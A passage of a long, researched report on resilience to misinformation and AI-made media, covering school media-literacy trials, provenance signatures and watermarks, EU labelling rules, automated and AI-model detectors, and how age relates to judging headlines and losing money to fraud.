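If a society teaches this skill only once, at school, it has to last for half a century, but the best evidence covers only four months. In Bihar, the taught pupils' advantage in judging health stories shrank only from 0.32 to 0.26 standard deviations over that time. The advantage also carried over to political stories that the lessons had never mentioned. Those stories came from the 2024 general election, when party loyalty might have been expected to outweigh a health course from the previous winter. This is good evidence that pupils had learned a method and not just a list of false claims.

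Other evidence for lasting gains from teaching is thinner. Loos and Ivan describe a study in which university students kept their gains for some weeks, but they found that research on younger pupils had not examined long-term effects. Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026), in *Rhyme or reason*, likewise say there is only limited information on how long the effects of traditional media-literacy teaching last.

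Skills may also fail to carry over from one technology to the next. This risk is as great for taught skills as for those picked up in childhood. The Bihar pupils applied their lessons to a new topic, but the trial did not test whether they could apply them to a new technology.

### Teaching people who left school long ago

If the skill can be taught, older people should be able to learn it too, without society having to wait for younger generations to replace them. Moore and Hancock (2022) tested this with MediaWise for Seniors, an online course that teaches lateral reading and other digital skills, in a study of 381 Americans aged 50 and over. Those who took the course became better at telling true headlines from false ones, and much more likely to research a headline before judging it. However, the study did not randomly assign participants, so those who took the course may have been keener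 to learn than those who did not.

*Psychological Interventions for Mis/Disinformation Detection* (Barnett, Warmelink and colleagues, 2026) reviews that study and 15 other attempts to protect people over 50. Only five taught general skills. Nine tried to correct particular falsehoods or to warn people about manipulators' tricks in advance, often through a game, and two used prompts or warnings. Nearly all the studies reported some benefit to older people.

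In Spain, 87 older people took part in a media-literacy course modelled partly on the American one. Those who attended at least five sessions became better at recognising true headlines, but improved less at spotting false ones. As a side effect, they also grew more confident in their judgements, though not necessarily more accurate. Barnett and colleagues warn that people who overestimate their ability may unintentionally pass on more false news. Overconfidence is also easy to miss, because many researchers measure media literacy by asking people how good they are. Partly for this reason, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Resilience to Misinformation*, developed a scale that includes knowledge questions with right and wrong answers.

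The other side effect in the review was that people shared less true news. In a Chinese study that included 80 people over 50, a prompt to think about accuracy reduced engagement with both true and false posts. The prompt didn't teach people how to tell them apart, so this result counts against reminders more than against lessons.

It is less clear whether older people learn as well as younger ones. Fendt and colleagues found that participants' age made no difference to the effect of lessons, and the Information Literacy Group's *Media and Information Literacy* summarises a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that came to the same conclusion. But the average age in the studies that Fendt and colleagues combined ranged from about 10 to 45, so they provide little evidence about pensioners. The review by Barnett and colleagues reports that older players of Bad News, a game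 in which the player acts as a manipulator, improved less than younger ones, though its designers had aimed it at people aged 15 to 35. People over 65 also held on to corrected beliefs less well than those aged 50 to 64, especially after three weeks. The review cites one study in which older players kept their gains for a week, but only five of its participants were over 50.

Reaching older people may be harder than teaching them. Barnett and colleagues note that researchers often recruit online, which leaves out some of the most vulnerable people, and that very little is known about people over 70. Many participants in the Spanish course dropped out. Chana R. Schoenberger, who wrote about the Bihar trial for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, reports that how to teach adults who have left school is still an open problem.

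In the trial's follow-up survey, Amar and colleagues also interviewed one parent or guardian of each pupil. Parents of pupils who had taken the course were better at telling true health stories from false ones, by 0.27 standard deviations, although they had never attended a class. The researchers think the homework and printed summaries may have started conversations at home. The finding needs repeating, because parents surprisingly gained as much as their children and the effect did not clearly extend beyond health stories. If it holds up, lessons for teenagers could protect some adults decades before the teenagers replace them.

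### What schools had done by 2026

Governments have been moving for some time towards the view that resilience has to be taught. According to Amar and colleagues, Finland has long included media literacy in its school curriculum, and Estonia and California are making similar efforts. New Jersey became the first US state to require media literacy teaching from kindergarten onwards. By 2019, Breakstone and colleagues had counted legislative initiatives in 18 states. In 2021 the United Nations General Assembly called on its members to promote media and information literacy. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, followed with programmes in 59 countries, on a budget of nearly $5 million for 2022 and 2023, or less than $85,000 per country.

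Most of this happened before anyone had good evidence that such courses work. Amar and colleagues believe they ran the first randomised trial of a sustained classroom programme, the type governments were already adopting. Most earlier trials tested something much smaller, such as a three-minute video or a single tweet.

Money need not be the main obstacle. The Bihar course cost about $4.84 per pupil, and the researchers estimate that it would cost less than $1 with existing teachers and a ready-made curriculum, though it might work less well. In The Wire's *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation*, one of the researchers cites a list of common barriers that also includes poor teacher training and the lack of a coordinated policy. Schoenberger notes that politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want schools to teach pupils to recognise it.

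The OECD plans to include a test of media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its tests of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. At present a ministry can count the schools that teach these skills, but cannot easily tell whether its pupils judge information better than those in other countries. The new test will let governments make that comparison, though it will not cover adults.

School lessons also take effect through generational turnover. If a country starts teaching every 16-year-old in 2026, the oldest people taught will be 30 in 2040 and 65 in 2075. If the skill lasts, the lessons will create a real cohort effect, but only in the year groups that had them. People who were already adults in 2026 will depend on voluntary courses, what they learn from their children, or protection that requires no learning.

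## The case that protection must come from outside the individual

Generational turnover and teaching both depend on people judging well what they see and hear. If nobody can tell AI-made media from real media, neither will help much, and protection will have to come from tools, platforms, institutions and law. Jeff Hancock, who co-wrote the study of MediaWise for Seniors, thinks that point is close. In an NBC News report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Is Intensifying a 'Collapse' of Trust Online, Experts Say*, he predicts that it will become essentially impossible to detect a fake just by looking at an image or video, and that advice such as counting the fingers will disappear.

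People can still learn to spot some fakes. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how researchers at the Australian National University trained people to recognise AI-made faces by six characteristics, with some reaching near-perfect accuracy. But such training, unlike lateral reading, loses its value as image generators improve. The case for outside protection holds even if people can detect some fakes, as long as checking everything takes more effort than they can keep up all day.

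### Signed records of where a file came from

One way to spare people the effort is to attach a record of its origin to each file. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, gives an example that runs roughly like this:

1. A company's AI system generates an image. The company's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
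2. The software puts the hash in a small record along with the name of the AI model and the time, and signs the record with a private key that only the company holds.
3. A user downloads the image and posts it on a social network.
4. The network uses the company's public key to confirm the signature, then recomputes the hash to confirm that the image is unchanged. If both checks succeed, it can display a note such as "AI-generated image (verified)".

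Forging such a record without the private key is practically impossible, but removing it is easy. If someone crops the image in software that drops the record, the network can only report that the source is unknown. A deceiver will therefore remove the record or use a generator that never adds one.

Signed records are more useful for proving that something is genuine than for exposing a fake. Truepic, a company that authenticates images, has worked with the chipmaker Qualcomm on phones that sign a photo as the camera takes it. An election office could sign its announcements in the same way, and voters could look for the signature instead of studying the official's face. Until most genuine files carry signatures, a missing one will be weak evidence of a fake.

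The main standard, called Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Fritz lists several faults in it. Nobody has to verify the information in a record, so a record with a valid signature can contain false statements. The specification accepts signatures even when the signer's certificate has expired or the issuer has revoked it. The records often exceed 10 kilobytes, and many image hosts strip them out to save space. Checking a record may also require contacting a company's server, which lets the company see who is checking what.

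### Watermarks and labels

A watermark is a pattern that software adds to the pixels of an image or the frames of a video, usually too faint for people to notice. Because it is part of the picture, it can survive when a website strips the attached record. But watermarks also protect people only against generators that add them. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) summarises a test by the company NewsGuard in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok failed to identify 78–95% of unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's Sora as AI-generated, and sometimes confirmed that the invented events had happened. Fritz concludes that no marking or detection technique is a complete solution by itself.

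Records and watermarks help most people only if a platform reads them and shows a label. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 items of AI-made content on five platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169. When it repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

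This was an easy test, since the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output. Some failures began with the generators. Meta did not appear to add Content Credentials to images from its own AI site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. The system worked where each company did its part. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. YouTube's figure may have risen since, because the platform began to detect and label realistic AI videos automatically in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*.

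Accurate labels don't help people who don't notice them. For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision, and watched them explore AI-made posts. Both groups frequently overlooked the platforms' labels and relied more on titles, descriptions and comments. Blind users had the most trouble, because screen readers could not always read the labels. The paper also cites earlier findings that people mistake information about a file's origin for evidence that its content is true. But a genuine, signed photograph of a flood can have a caption that names the wrong country.

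Labels can also harm honest creators. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* mentions a study in which listeners engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI-generated, even when a human had composed it.

### The EU's labelling duties in December 2026

Companies adopted most of these measures voluntarily, but the European Union now requires some of them by law. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that offer generative AI must put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video it produces, and must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Organisations and professionals who publish a deepfake must disclose it in a way people can notice without any special tool, so a hidden watermark is not enough.

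These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has ended. Companies that break the marking rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. On 2 December, the EU also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

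Enforcement has barely started. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效* (2026) that Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, and that common technical standards for marking are still being prepared. Meanwhile, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

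The law also leaves a large gap by exempting people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, even if they post deepfakes on social media. If a private citizen made the fake video about the polling station, the company behind the video generator would have to mark the file, but the citizen would have no duty under the Act to tell anyone that it was fake.

### Automated detectors

Detectors look for signs of AI in the content or for a mark that the generator left. Several companies, including Meta and TikTok, launched detectors in 2026, according to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. In August, Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen companies that make AI images or videos. It found tools for six of the companies and fooled all but one of the tools. The Reuters Institute found that text detectors work better on long passages than short ones, and that even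 Pangram, which scores very well in independent tests, makes mistakes.

General-purpose AI models may become better detectors than these. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 vision-language models (AI systems that interpret both images and text) a test that 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69 had already taken. Of the 198 portraits in the test, a third were real photographs and the rest were versions of the same faces that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 had generated in July 2025. Each adult had judged 20 portraits, half of them real, as "real" or "AI". The models saw the same four labelled examples as the adults and judged one image at a time, and the researchers weighted the models' scores to match the adults' half-real mix.

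Adults were right 85% of the time on average, and those in their twenties, the best age group, were right 88.5% of the time. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 scored about 87%, too close to the young adults' score to tell which did better. Among five models released by July, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8%, and Anthropic's claude-fable-5 identified every AI portrait. Discernment (d′) was 3.1 for gpt-5.6-sol and 3.4 for claude-fable-5, against 2.3 for adults in their twenties. When the researchers repeated the test five times with different examples, both models averaged about 92%.

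Kim and colleagues add in their title that the models have not overtaken people's calibration. They mean response bias, rather than the usual sense of calibration, in which stated confidence matches accuracy. The July leaders did well in the usual sense; for example, gpt-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. People of every age leaned almost equally towards "real" and "AI", but claude-fable-5 leaned so far towards "AI" that it rejected 22.7% of the real photographs. It therefore scored only 88.6% on the main test, about the same as a person in their twenties, despite its superior discernment. The other leader, gpt-5.6-sol, leaned towards "real" and missed about 13% of the AI portraits.

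The consequences for someone who relies on the tool depend on how common fakes are. Suppose a user checks 1,000 portraits, 50 of them AI-made, and each judge performs as it did in the study.

| Judge | Fakes caught, of 50 | Real photos called fake, of 950 | Share of "fake" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 44 | 14 | 75% |
| Adults in their twenties | 44 | 109 | 29% |
| claude-fable-5 | 50 | 216 | 19% |
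| claude-opus-4.8 | 48 | 648 | 7% |

(The row for adults assumes that they err equally often on real and AI-made portraits.)

A user who believes every warning from claude-fable-5 will dismiss about four real photographs for each fake. That might suit a bank that can check flagged identity photos by other means, but it would work badly for a news feed. The balance that Kim and colleagues admire in people is not ideal for a feed either. Where most photos are real, leaning slightly towards "real" prevents many false alarms, which is why gpt-5.6-sol catches as many fakes as the young adults but makes about an eighth as many mistakes on real photographs. Users need to know which way a tool leans, and a single accuracy score does not show this.

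The verdicts were also unstable. Across all 19 models, about one in four changed at least once when the researchers varied the labelled examples, partly because some models answer differently from one run to the next. The models' stated reasons were also a poor guide to whether they were right. They often cited overly smooth skin both when they correctly identified an AI portrait and when they mistook a real one for AI.

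The study covers only portraits from two generators that were a year old at the time of the test. The images had also been online since August 2025, so some models' training data may have included them. The results therefore don't show how well the same models would do on new video or cloned voices.

### Calling back

Verification routines protect people without requiring them to detect a fake. If a caller who sounds like her grandson asks for money, a grandmother can hang up and ring the number she already has for him. Some families agree on a code word. A bank can hold an unusual transfer and phone the customer on a number it had on file before the request arrived. These routines don't depend on how good the cloned voice is, so they will work as well in 2040 as they do now.

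Checking a request through a second channel works only if the deceiver can't reach that channel and people use it even when a relative seems to be in danger and begs them not to hang up. A customer who believes the story may also confirm the transfer when the bank calls. Call-backs do little against a video that thousands of strangers are sharing, since most viewers have nobody to call.

### The cost of doubting everything

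Cuihua Shen, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, who co-authored the media-literacy scale mentioned earlier, objects to leaving individuals to protect themselves, even if they could. *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (Russell, 2026) reports that she thinks trusting one's eyes used to be useful because it saved mental effort. If people have to doubt every picture, they lose that saving, and the platforms that spread the fakes shift that effort onto their users.

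Shen compares online media to a reservoir, which a few polluters can spoil for everybody. Nobody expects each household to test its own water, and she considers scepticism a similarly inefficient response to bad information. She still teaches media literacy, but told UC Davis that it is not enough. When someone falls for a scam, she argues, asking only whether they had enough training hides the systemic causes. In *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, Hopke blames one such cause, the algorithms that favour and pay for highly emotional material.

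People also come to trust true information less, as they did at first after the lessons in Bihar, and *Echoes of Doubt* notes that warnings about deception can have the same side effect. Renee Hobbs, a professor of communication studies whom NBC News interviewed alongside Hancock, fears that if doubt is constant, people may sensibly stop paying attention and then stop caring whether anything is true.

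The pollution analogy is weaker on who should clean up. Chemists can agree on what makes water unsafe, but somebody has to decide which claims are false. Singapore passed a law in 2019 that penalises people and platforms for spreading falsehoods, and critics say ministers can use it to silence them.

### Susceptibility as a product of surroundings

If falling for misinformation depends largely on people's surroundings, changing those surroundings could protect them more than changing how they think. Joshi makes this argument in *Understanding Misinformation Susceptibility in Generation Z Adults*, a 2026 dissertation at Georgia State University. Joshi tested how well 253 people aged 18 to 26 could tell true headlines from false ones, asked them open-ended questions, and interviewed 12 people at length.

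Participants at every level of skill understood misinformation well but applied what they knew inconsistently. Fatigue, overwhelm and lack of trust got in the way, and people who did check something often did so with others. Some participants from marginalised communities described harm from content that attacked their identity. In some cases the harm did not seem to depend on anyone believing the content, so better judgement would not prevent it. Joshi concludes that susceptibility is better understood as "ecological", a product of people and their environment, than as a stable trait.

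This weakens the argument for turnover. A cohort that is good at judging information would keep less of its advantage in old age if that advantage depended on having time, energy and trustworthy company. But the evidence for Joshi's conclusion comes mostly from self-reports, and the study did not compare similar people in different surroundings. The study's statistical results partly support the rival view that resilience has to be taught. Digital literacy, especially knowing how algorithms choose what people see, predicted how well people told true from false, while isolation, uncertainty about oneself, rigid thinking and perceived discrimination did not.

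### What the tools ask of their users

Supporters of teaching can reply that most outside protection works only for people who have the skills to use it. Fritz observes that users need media literacy to understand what a verified credential means. Someone who uses a detector has to suspect an item, choose a tool, know which kind of error it tends to make and decide whether to believe it. According to Russell, LinkedIn's button for reporting AI "slop" (low-quality content made in bulk) cut the reach of such posts by 40% in its first month, but even that depended on more than a million people pressing it.

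Use of the tools may also differ by age. Fact-checkers offer free outside protection, yet in Boulianne's survey older adults used them much less than younger ones. If AI detectors follow the same pattern, voluntary tools will widen the gap between young and old, at least at first. A simple routine or a tool built into a phone might spread more evenly across age groups, and older people who doubt their ability to spot fakes could have more reason to use it.

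Protections that work by default, such as a bank's hold on a large transfer or a platform's automatic label, depend much less on who chooses to use them. But they require people to trust the bank or platform to decide for them, so a low-trust society may resist the measures that demand the least skill.

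## Who judges online information better, the young or the old

When researchers ask people to judge headlines, older people usually do better than young people. The case for generational turnover assumes that the old are the easiest to deceive, but its evidence is about sharing. Older Americans posted several times as many fake articles on Facebook in 2016 as young ones did. The difference matters because lessons and tools help most if they reach the people who are easiest to deceive.

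### Thirty-one experiments with headlines

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pools the raw answers from 31 American experiments in which adults judged true and false headlines one at a time. The data contain 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people aged 18 to 88. The search for studies ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results describe the period before chatbots were common.

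Because the researchers had every answer, they could fit a single statistical model to all of them instead of averaging the studies' published results. The model predicts how likely a person is to call a headline true. It starts from a general tendency to answer "true", adds a boost if the headline is true, and adjusts both for the person's age, gender, education, politics and analytical thinking. A characteristic affects response bias if it changes the chance of a "true" answer equally for all headlines, and discernment if it changes the difference between true and false headlines. The model also lets individual people, headlines and studies differ from the average, so an unusually easy set of headlines should not be mistaken for an effect of age.

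Discernment is measured in d′, which is based on the z function, and averaged 1.19. The effects of age, education and analytical thinking are differences between people two standard deviations apart, which for age is about 31 years.

| Characteristic | Effect on discernment (95% interval) | Effect on leaning (positive = towards "true") |
|---|---|---|
| About 31 years older | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | −0.19 |
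| More analytical thinking | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 |
| Republican, not Democrat | −0.42 (−0.51 to −0.32) | 0.12 |
| More formal education | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | 0.10 |
| Female, not male | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) | −0.07 |

(The leaning has the opposite sign to c.)

Older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones and were also more inclined to answer "false". For two people aged 26 and 57 who are average in every other way, the model implies that both will recognise about 71% of true headlines, but that the younger will believe about 33% of false headlines and the older about 21%. The older person's extra suspicion would normally make her reject more true headlines, but her better discernment offsets this.

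This is good evidence about how American adults judge single headlines. It is weaker evidence about how they judge news online, where most of it is true, because almost all the experiments showed equal numbers of true and false items. Sultan and colleagues also warn that older people who take part in online studies probably have better digital skills than their peers. The choice of participants matters, since people recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site MTurk outscored those from another panel, Lucid, by 0.60, more than the effect of a 31-year age difference.

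### The Misinformation Susceptibility Test

Misinformation researchers have usually written their own headline tests, which makes scores hard to compare. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) set out to build a standard test in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, examples of conspiracy theories and misleading headlines, and had it write thousands of fake headlines. They took the true headlines from outlets that a media-rating site scores as accurate and unbiased, such as Reuters and the Pew Research Center.

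The researchers discarded duplicates and clearly unsuitable headlines, which left 413. Four misinformation experts independently sorted these into true and false, and the researchers kept the 289 that at least three experts classified correctly. A further review cut the list to 100, which 409 Americans then judged. From their answers, the researchers chose the ten true and ten false headlines that best separated strong judges from weak ones while still ranging from easy to hard. One of the false headlines is "Certain Vaccines Are Loaded with Dangerous Chemicals and Toxins", and one of the true ones is "Hyatt Will Remove Small Bottles from Hotel Bathrooms". The score is the number of correct answers out of 20. Someone who guesses will average 10. The median was 14 in a sample of 3,479 Americans chosen to match the national population.

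YouGov gave the test, with three headlines slightly reworded, to 1,516 American adults between 3 and 9 April 2023. According to the University of Cambridge's *‘Very online’ Gen Z and millennials are most vulnerable to fake news*, 11% of those aged 18 to 29 got a high score (more than 16 correct), compared with 36% of those aged 65 or older. 36% of the youngest group and 9% of the oldest got a low score (10 or fewer correct). On average, under-45s got 12 right and those 45 or older got 15.

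The older group's lead was larger on real headlines (8 correct out of 10, compared with 6) than on fake ones (7 compared with 6). For example, 72% of people aged 45 and over believed the Hyatt story, compared with 55% of younger adults. The rounded averages for all the headlines give a d′ of roughly 1.4 for the older group and 0.5 for the younger. They also show the older group leaning slightly towards "true", whereas Sultan and colleagues found the opposite. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, another American study, reports that older people discerned better than younger people but did not lean more towards either answer. Older people's better discernment is thus the more dependable finding, while the direction in which they lean seems to vary with the headlines.

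The YouGov survey also weakens the idea that time online teaches people to spot fakes. Among people who spent two hours or less a day online for recreation, 30% got a high score, compared with 15% of those who spent nine hours or more. But younger people spend more time online, and these figures don't separate the effect of hours from that of age. People who struggle to tell true from false may also like being online more.

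### Volunteers from 24 countries

The test's creators also put it on a public website. In *Profiling misinformation susceptibility* (2025), Kyrychenko, Koo and colleagues analysed the answers of 66,242 people in 24 countries who took it between June 2023 and July 2024. Dolan reports in *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds* (2025) that Generation Z did worst. The average scores were 16.4 for Generation Z, 17.6 for Millennials, 17.9 for Generation X and 17.8 for Baby Boomers, according to ASIS International's *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?*

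Most of the gap lies between Generation Z and Millennials. Scores barely change after that, so judgement does not improve steadily with age among these volunteers. The whole gap is only about 1.4 headlines out of 20, but the researchers argue that a small difference can matter because people see so much information online.

The sample is huge but unrepresentative. People found the site through press releases, social media, universities and friends, and chose to take a test of their judgement. Even Generation Z's average was well above the American median of 14. About 52,000 participants called themselves liberal and only about 4,500 conservative. The test exists only in English, so participants in Romania or China had to be able to read English headlines, many of which were about American politics. This makes the country rankings nearly useless. The effect of self-selection on the age gap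 is harder to predict. If the site attracted retired people who follow the news closely and students whose lecturer had sent them a link, the gap would look larger than it is in the population.

Generation Z did best on one measure, how well people knew their own ability. Participants rated their ability to tell real news from fake on a five-point scale, and these ratings correlated most strongly with actual scores among the youngest. Generation Z was also less confident than other generations. Knowing one's limits could be valuable, since a person who expects to be fooled has more reason to check a source or use a detector.

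The finding may not be robust, though. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* found little or no difference between demographic groups in how well people knew when they were right. Older volunteers on the MIST website also scored close to the maximum, which left less variation for their self-ratings to match. This ceiling effect could explain some of the apparent difference in self-knowledge.

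### Schooling and discernment

The website study also found that people with less schooling scored lower. People with a high-school education or less averaged 16.4, those with some university but no degree 17.0, those with a bachelor's degree 17.6 and those with a graduate or professional degree 17.9. Sultan and colleagues, by contrast, found no credible effect of education on discernment (estimate 0.07, interval 0.00 to 0.13), but more educated people were slightly more inclined to call any headline true.

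The results probably differ because the studies held different things constant. Sultan and colleagues included analytical thinking in their model, measured with trick questions such as "A bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?" The right answer is five cents, though ten is tempting. People with more education tend to do better on such questions. If school makes people more reflective, or if reflective people stay at school longer, much of the benefit will appear in the model as an effect of analytical thinking, and little as an effect of education itself. The website study did not include such questions, so its education result includes any effect that works through reasoning.

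Other differences between the studies support the same explanation. The 31 experiments had recorded education inconsistently, so Sultan and colleagues reduced it to three levels, and four experiments had not recorded it. Imprecise measurements tend to hide small effects, whereas a sample of 66,000 can reveal them. The two results are compatible if more educated people judge slightly better, mostly because they have more practice at thinking twice. In that case a country will gain little resilience by keeping young people in education for longer, unless the extra years teach them to reason or to check sources.

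### Why better judges share more falsehoods

*Partisanship and Older Americans’ Engagement with Dubious Political News* (Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler, 2024) reports that older Americans visit and share dubious news sites far more often than younger ones, according to records of online behavior. In survey experiments, however, they are no worse at telling false news from accurate news, and may be better. If older people were simply less competent, they would do worse in both kinds of study.

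Scores on headline tests may depend more on knowledge of the news than on skill at checking it. At least one of the true headlines in the MIST dates from 2018, when the people aged 18 to 29 in YouGov's survey were between 12 and 24. Many older respondents would have been following the news that year. Older people's lead was larger on real headlines than on fake ones, which fits this explanation. But they also did a little better on the fakes, which GPT-2 had invented and nobody could have remembered as news. Knowledge might still help there, since a person who knows how governments work will find some of the fakes absurd.

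Pehlivanoglu, Lighthall and colleagues (2022), in *Aging in an "Infodemic"*, tested 243 Americans aged 61 to 87 and 265 psychology undergraduates between March and November 2020. Participants saw six real and six fake full-length articles, each for at least a minute. The older group followed the news for about twice as long each day, but the two groups judged the articles equally well. On everyday topics, for example, the older people recognised 85% of fake articles and the students 83%. The researchers suggest that the extra detail in a full article may remove age differences that appear with short messages. The comparison is narrow, however, because undergraduates are not typical young adults, and the older people did as well as the students on trick questions, which suggests that they were sharper than most people their age.

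Repetition may better explain what happens outside the laboratory. Most experiments show each headline once, whereas a false story on social media may appear many times. Lyons (2023), in *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, reanalysed three national surveys in which 8,730 people rated headlines in two waves. Having seen a headline before made people more likely to believe it, and this effect grew with age. It was strongest among people aged 60 and over, especially for false news. Someone who does well on a test of unfamiliar headlines can therefore still come to believe a rumour after seeing it repeatedly.

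Corrections may help older adults less than younger ones. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which younger and older adults read fake headlines once or three times, then read true headlines that corrected them, and took a memory test one to three days later. Both groups were equally good at noticing the corrections, but the younger adults remembered them better. Repeating the fake headlines helped both groups notice and remember the corrections. It did harm only when people forgot that a headline had been corrected, in which case the false version came to mind more easily.

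Lyons and colleagues put more weight on partisanship. According to Dolan (2024), they conclude that older adults can recognise false content but engage with it because of stronger partisan bias and more entrenched political identities. In the Harvard Gazette (2026), Lyons explains that people rely more on prior knowledge as they age, which saves mental effort, but that in politics this knowledge is more likely to be biased because older people are more consistently partisan. He also says that older people are more reflective on average, but that reflection helps them less than it helps the young in rejecting false news.

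Another team found similar results. MedBound Times' *Older Adults Share More Political Misinformation. Here's Why* describes University of Colorado Boulder research on nearly 2,500 adults in the United States and Brazil, in which people aged 55 and over were more likely to share political misinformation. The researchers attributed this to stronger partisanship rather than an inability to tell real news from fake.

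In a more troubling version of this argument, the older group's good test scores are themselves a product of partisanship. Notes on the blog snurb.info describe an analysis in which older adults who appeared more discerning turned out to be Republicans who strongly rejected false stories favourable to Democrats. On a test with many such stories, party loyalty would raise their scores. This could inflate some results but is unlikely to explain all of them. Sultan and colleagues found that agreement between a headline and a person's politics changed how inclined people were to call it true, but had no credible effect on discernment. Nor did discernment differ between political headlines and those on COVID-19 or general health. Their model did not test whether older people in particular respond more strongly to headlines that suit their side, so the objection remains partly open.

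Partisanship cannot fully explain the sharing either. In a talk, *Dubious News and the Aging American*, Lyons reports that older Americans also consume and share more low-credibility health content. He says their relatively high news literacy does not reliably predict what they do in the real world. One study cited by Kemp and colleagues found that older adults shared false health stories that were personally relevant to them even after a prompt to consider accuracy. People who forward a story about arthritis to a friend may be thinking about the friend rather than the evidence.

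Greater interest in politics is a weaker explanation, at least by itself, because age did not predict who shared ordinary hard news in the 2016 Facebook data. Lyons and colleagues suggest that the type of content matters. Surveys have seldom tested older people on one category of dubious material that they engage with a lot, so a test made up of plainly true and plainly false headlines may miss the mistakes they make with it.

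Finally, the two kinds of study may reflect different people. A headline test measures the average older person, but a few heavy sharers can account for most of the false stories a group shares. Nearly nine in ten of the over-65s in the 2016 Facebook study shared no fake articles. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite an analysis of Twitter during the same campaign in which "supersharers", whom they describe as users over 50, posted 80% of the fake news. If one pensioner in ten shares dozens of false stories and the other nine share none, older people can be better than the young at judging headlines and still share far more false stories in total.

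These explanations can all be true, but they suggest different remedies. Teaching older people to recognise fakes would do little about partisans who can already recognise them. Showing people fewer repeated posts, or limiting accounts that share unusually large amounts of false news, might achieve more.

### Very old age

Most studies include few people over 75, so their averages for "older adults" could hide a decline late in life. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues looked for one among participants aged 61 to 87 and found weaknesses only towards the top of this range, and only in some circumstances. The oldest participants caught fewer fake COVID-19 stories if they had scored low on analytical thinking, and fewer fake everyday stories if they were in a more positive mood. Among participants who followed the news most, the ability to catch fakes also declined with age, which could be because they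 had met some stories repeatedly and found them familiar.

The researchers propose that accumulated knowledge makes up for slower reasoning until very old age, when it no longer can. This is plausible but needs more support, because they ran these unplanned analyses at the request of reviewers, and each result depends on a combination of several factors. If the pattern holds, it would explain how people in their sixties can score well on average while people in their eighties are vulnerable.

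### Money lost to fraud

People lose nothing when they misjudge a headline. Fraud figures are closer to the harm that resilience is supposed to prevent. Which age group does worse in them depends on whether one counts the victims or the money lost.

Among people who reported fraud to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024, 44% of those in their twenties had lost money, compared with 24% of those in their seventies. Older people who lost money typically lost more, with a median loss of $1,000 for those in their seventies and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over, compared with $417 for those in their twenties. People over 60 filed the most complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that year and had the largest total losses, at nearly $5 billion.

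The FTC's percentages fit the headline studies, but they do not show that young people are nearly twice as likely to be defrauded, because they cover only people who reported something. An older person who recognises a scam call and reports it lowers the percentage for her age group, while a younger person who just hangs up leaves the percentage for his unchanged. The FBI's totals are hard to compare across age groups because the oldest group includes everyone over 60, while most of the others span ten years.

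The size of a loss also depends on how much there is to steal. A retired couple with savings can lose far more in one phone call than a student, even if the couple is harder to fool. Today's young adults will probably have more savings when they retire, so criminals will have more reason to target them, whatever they learned about the internet as children.

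## Age and the detection of AI-made images, voices and video

Older people tend to judge headlines better than young people do, but they are worse at telling AI-made faces, voices and videos from real ones. One likely reason is that the knowledge that helps them with headlines is of little use with a portrait of a stranger, which viewers have to judge by eye and with some familiarity with what AI systems produce. Generational turnover is therefore more likely to help here than with headlines, but only if today's young people keep their lead as the generators improve.

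### Twenty portraits, real or AI

In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 online between August 2025 and January 2026. Kim and colleagues later gave the same test to AI models.

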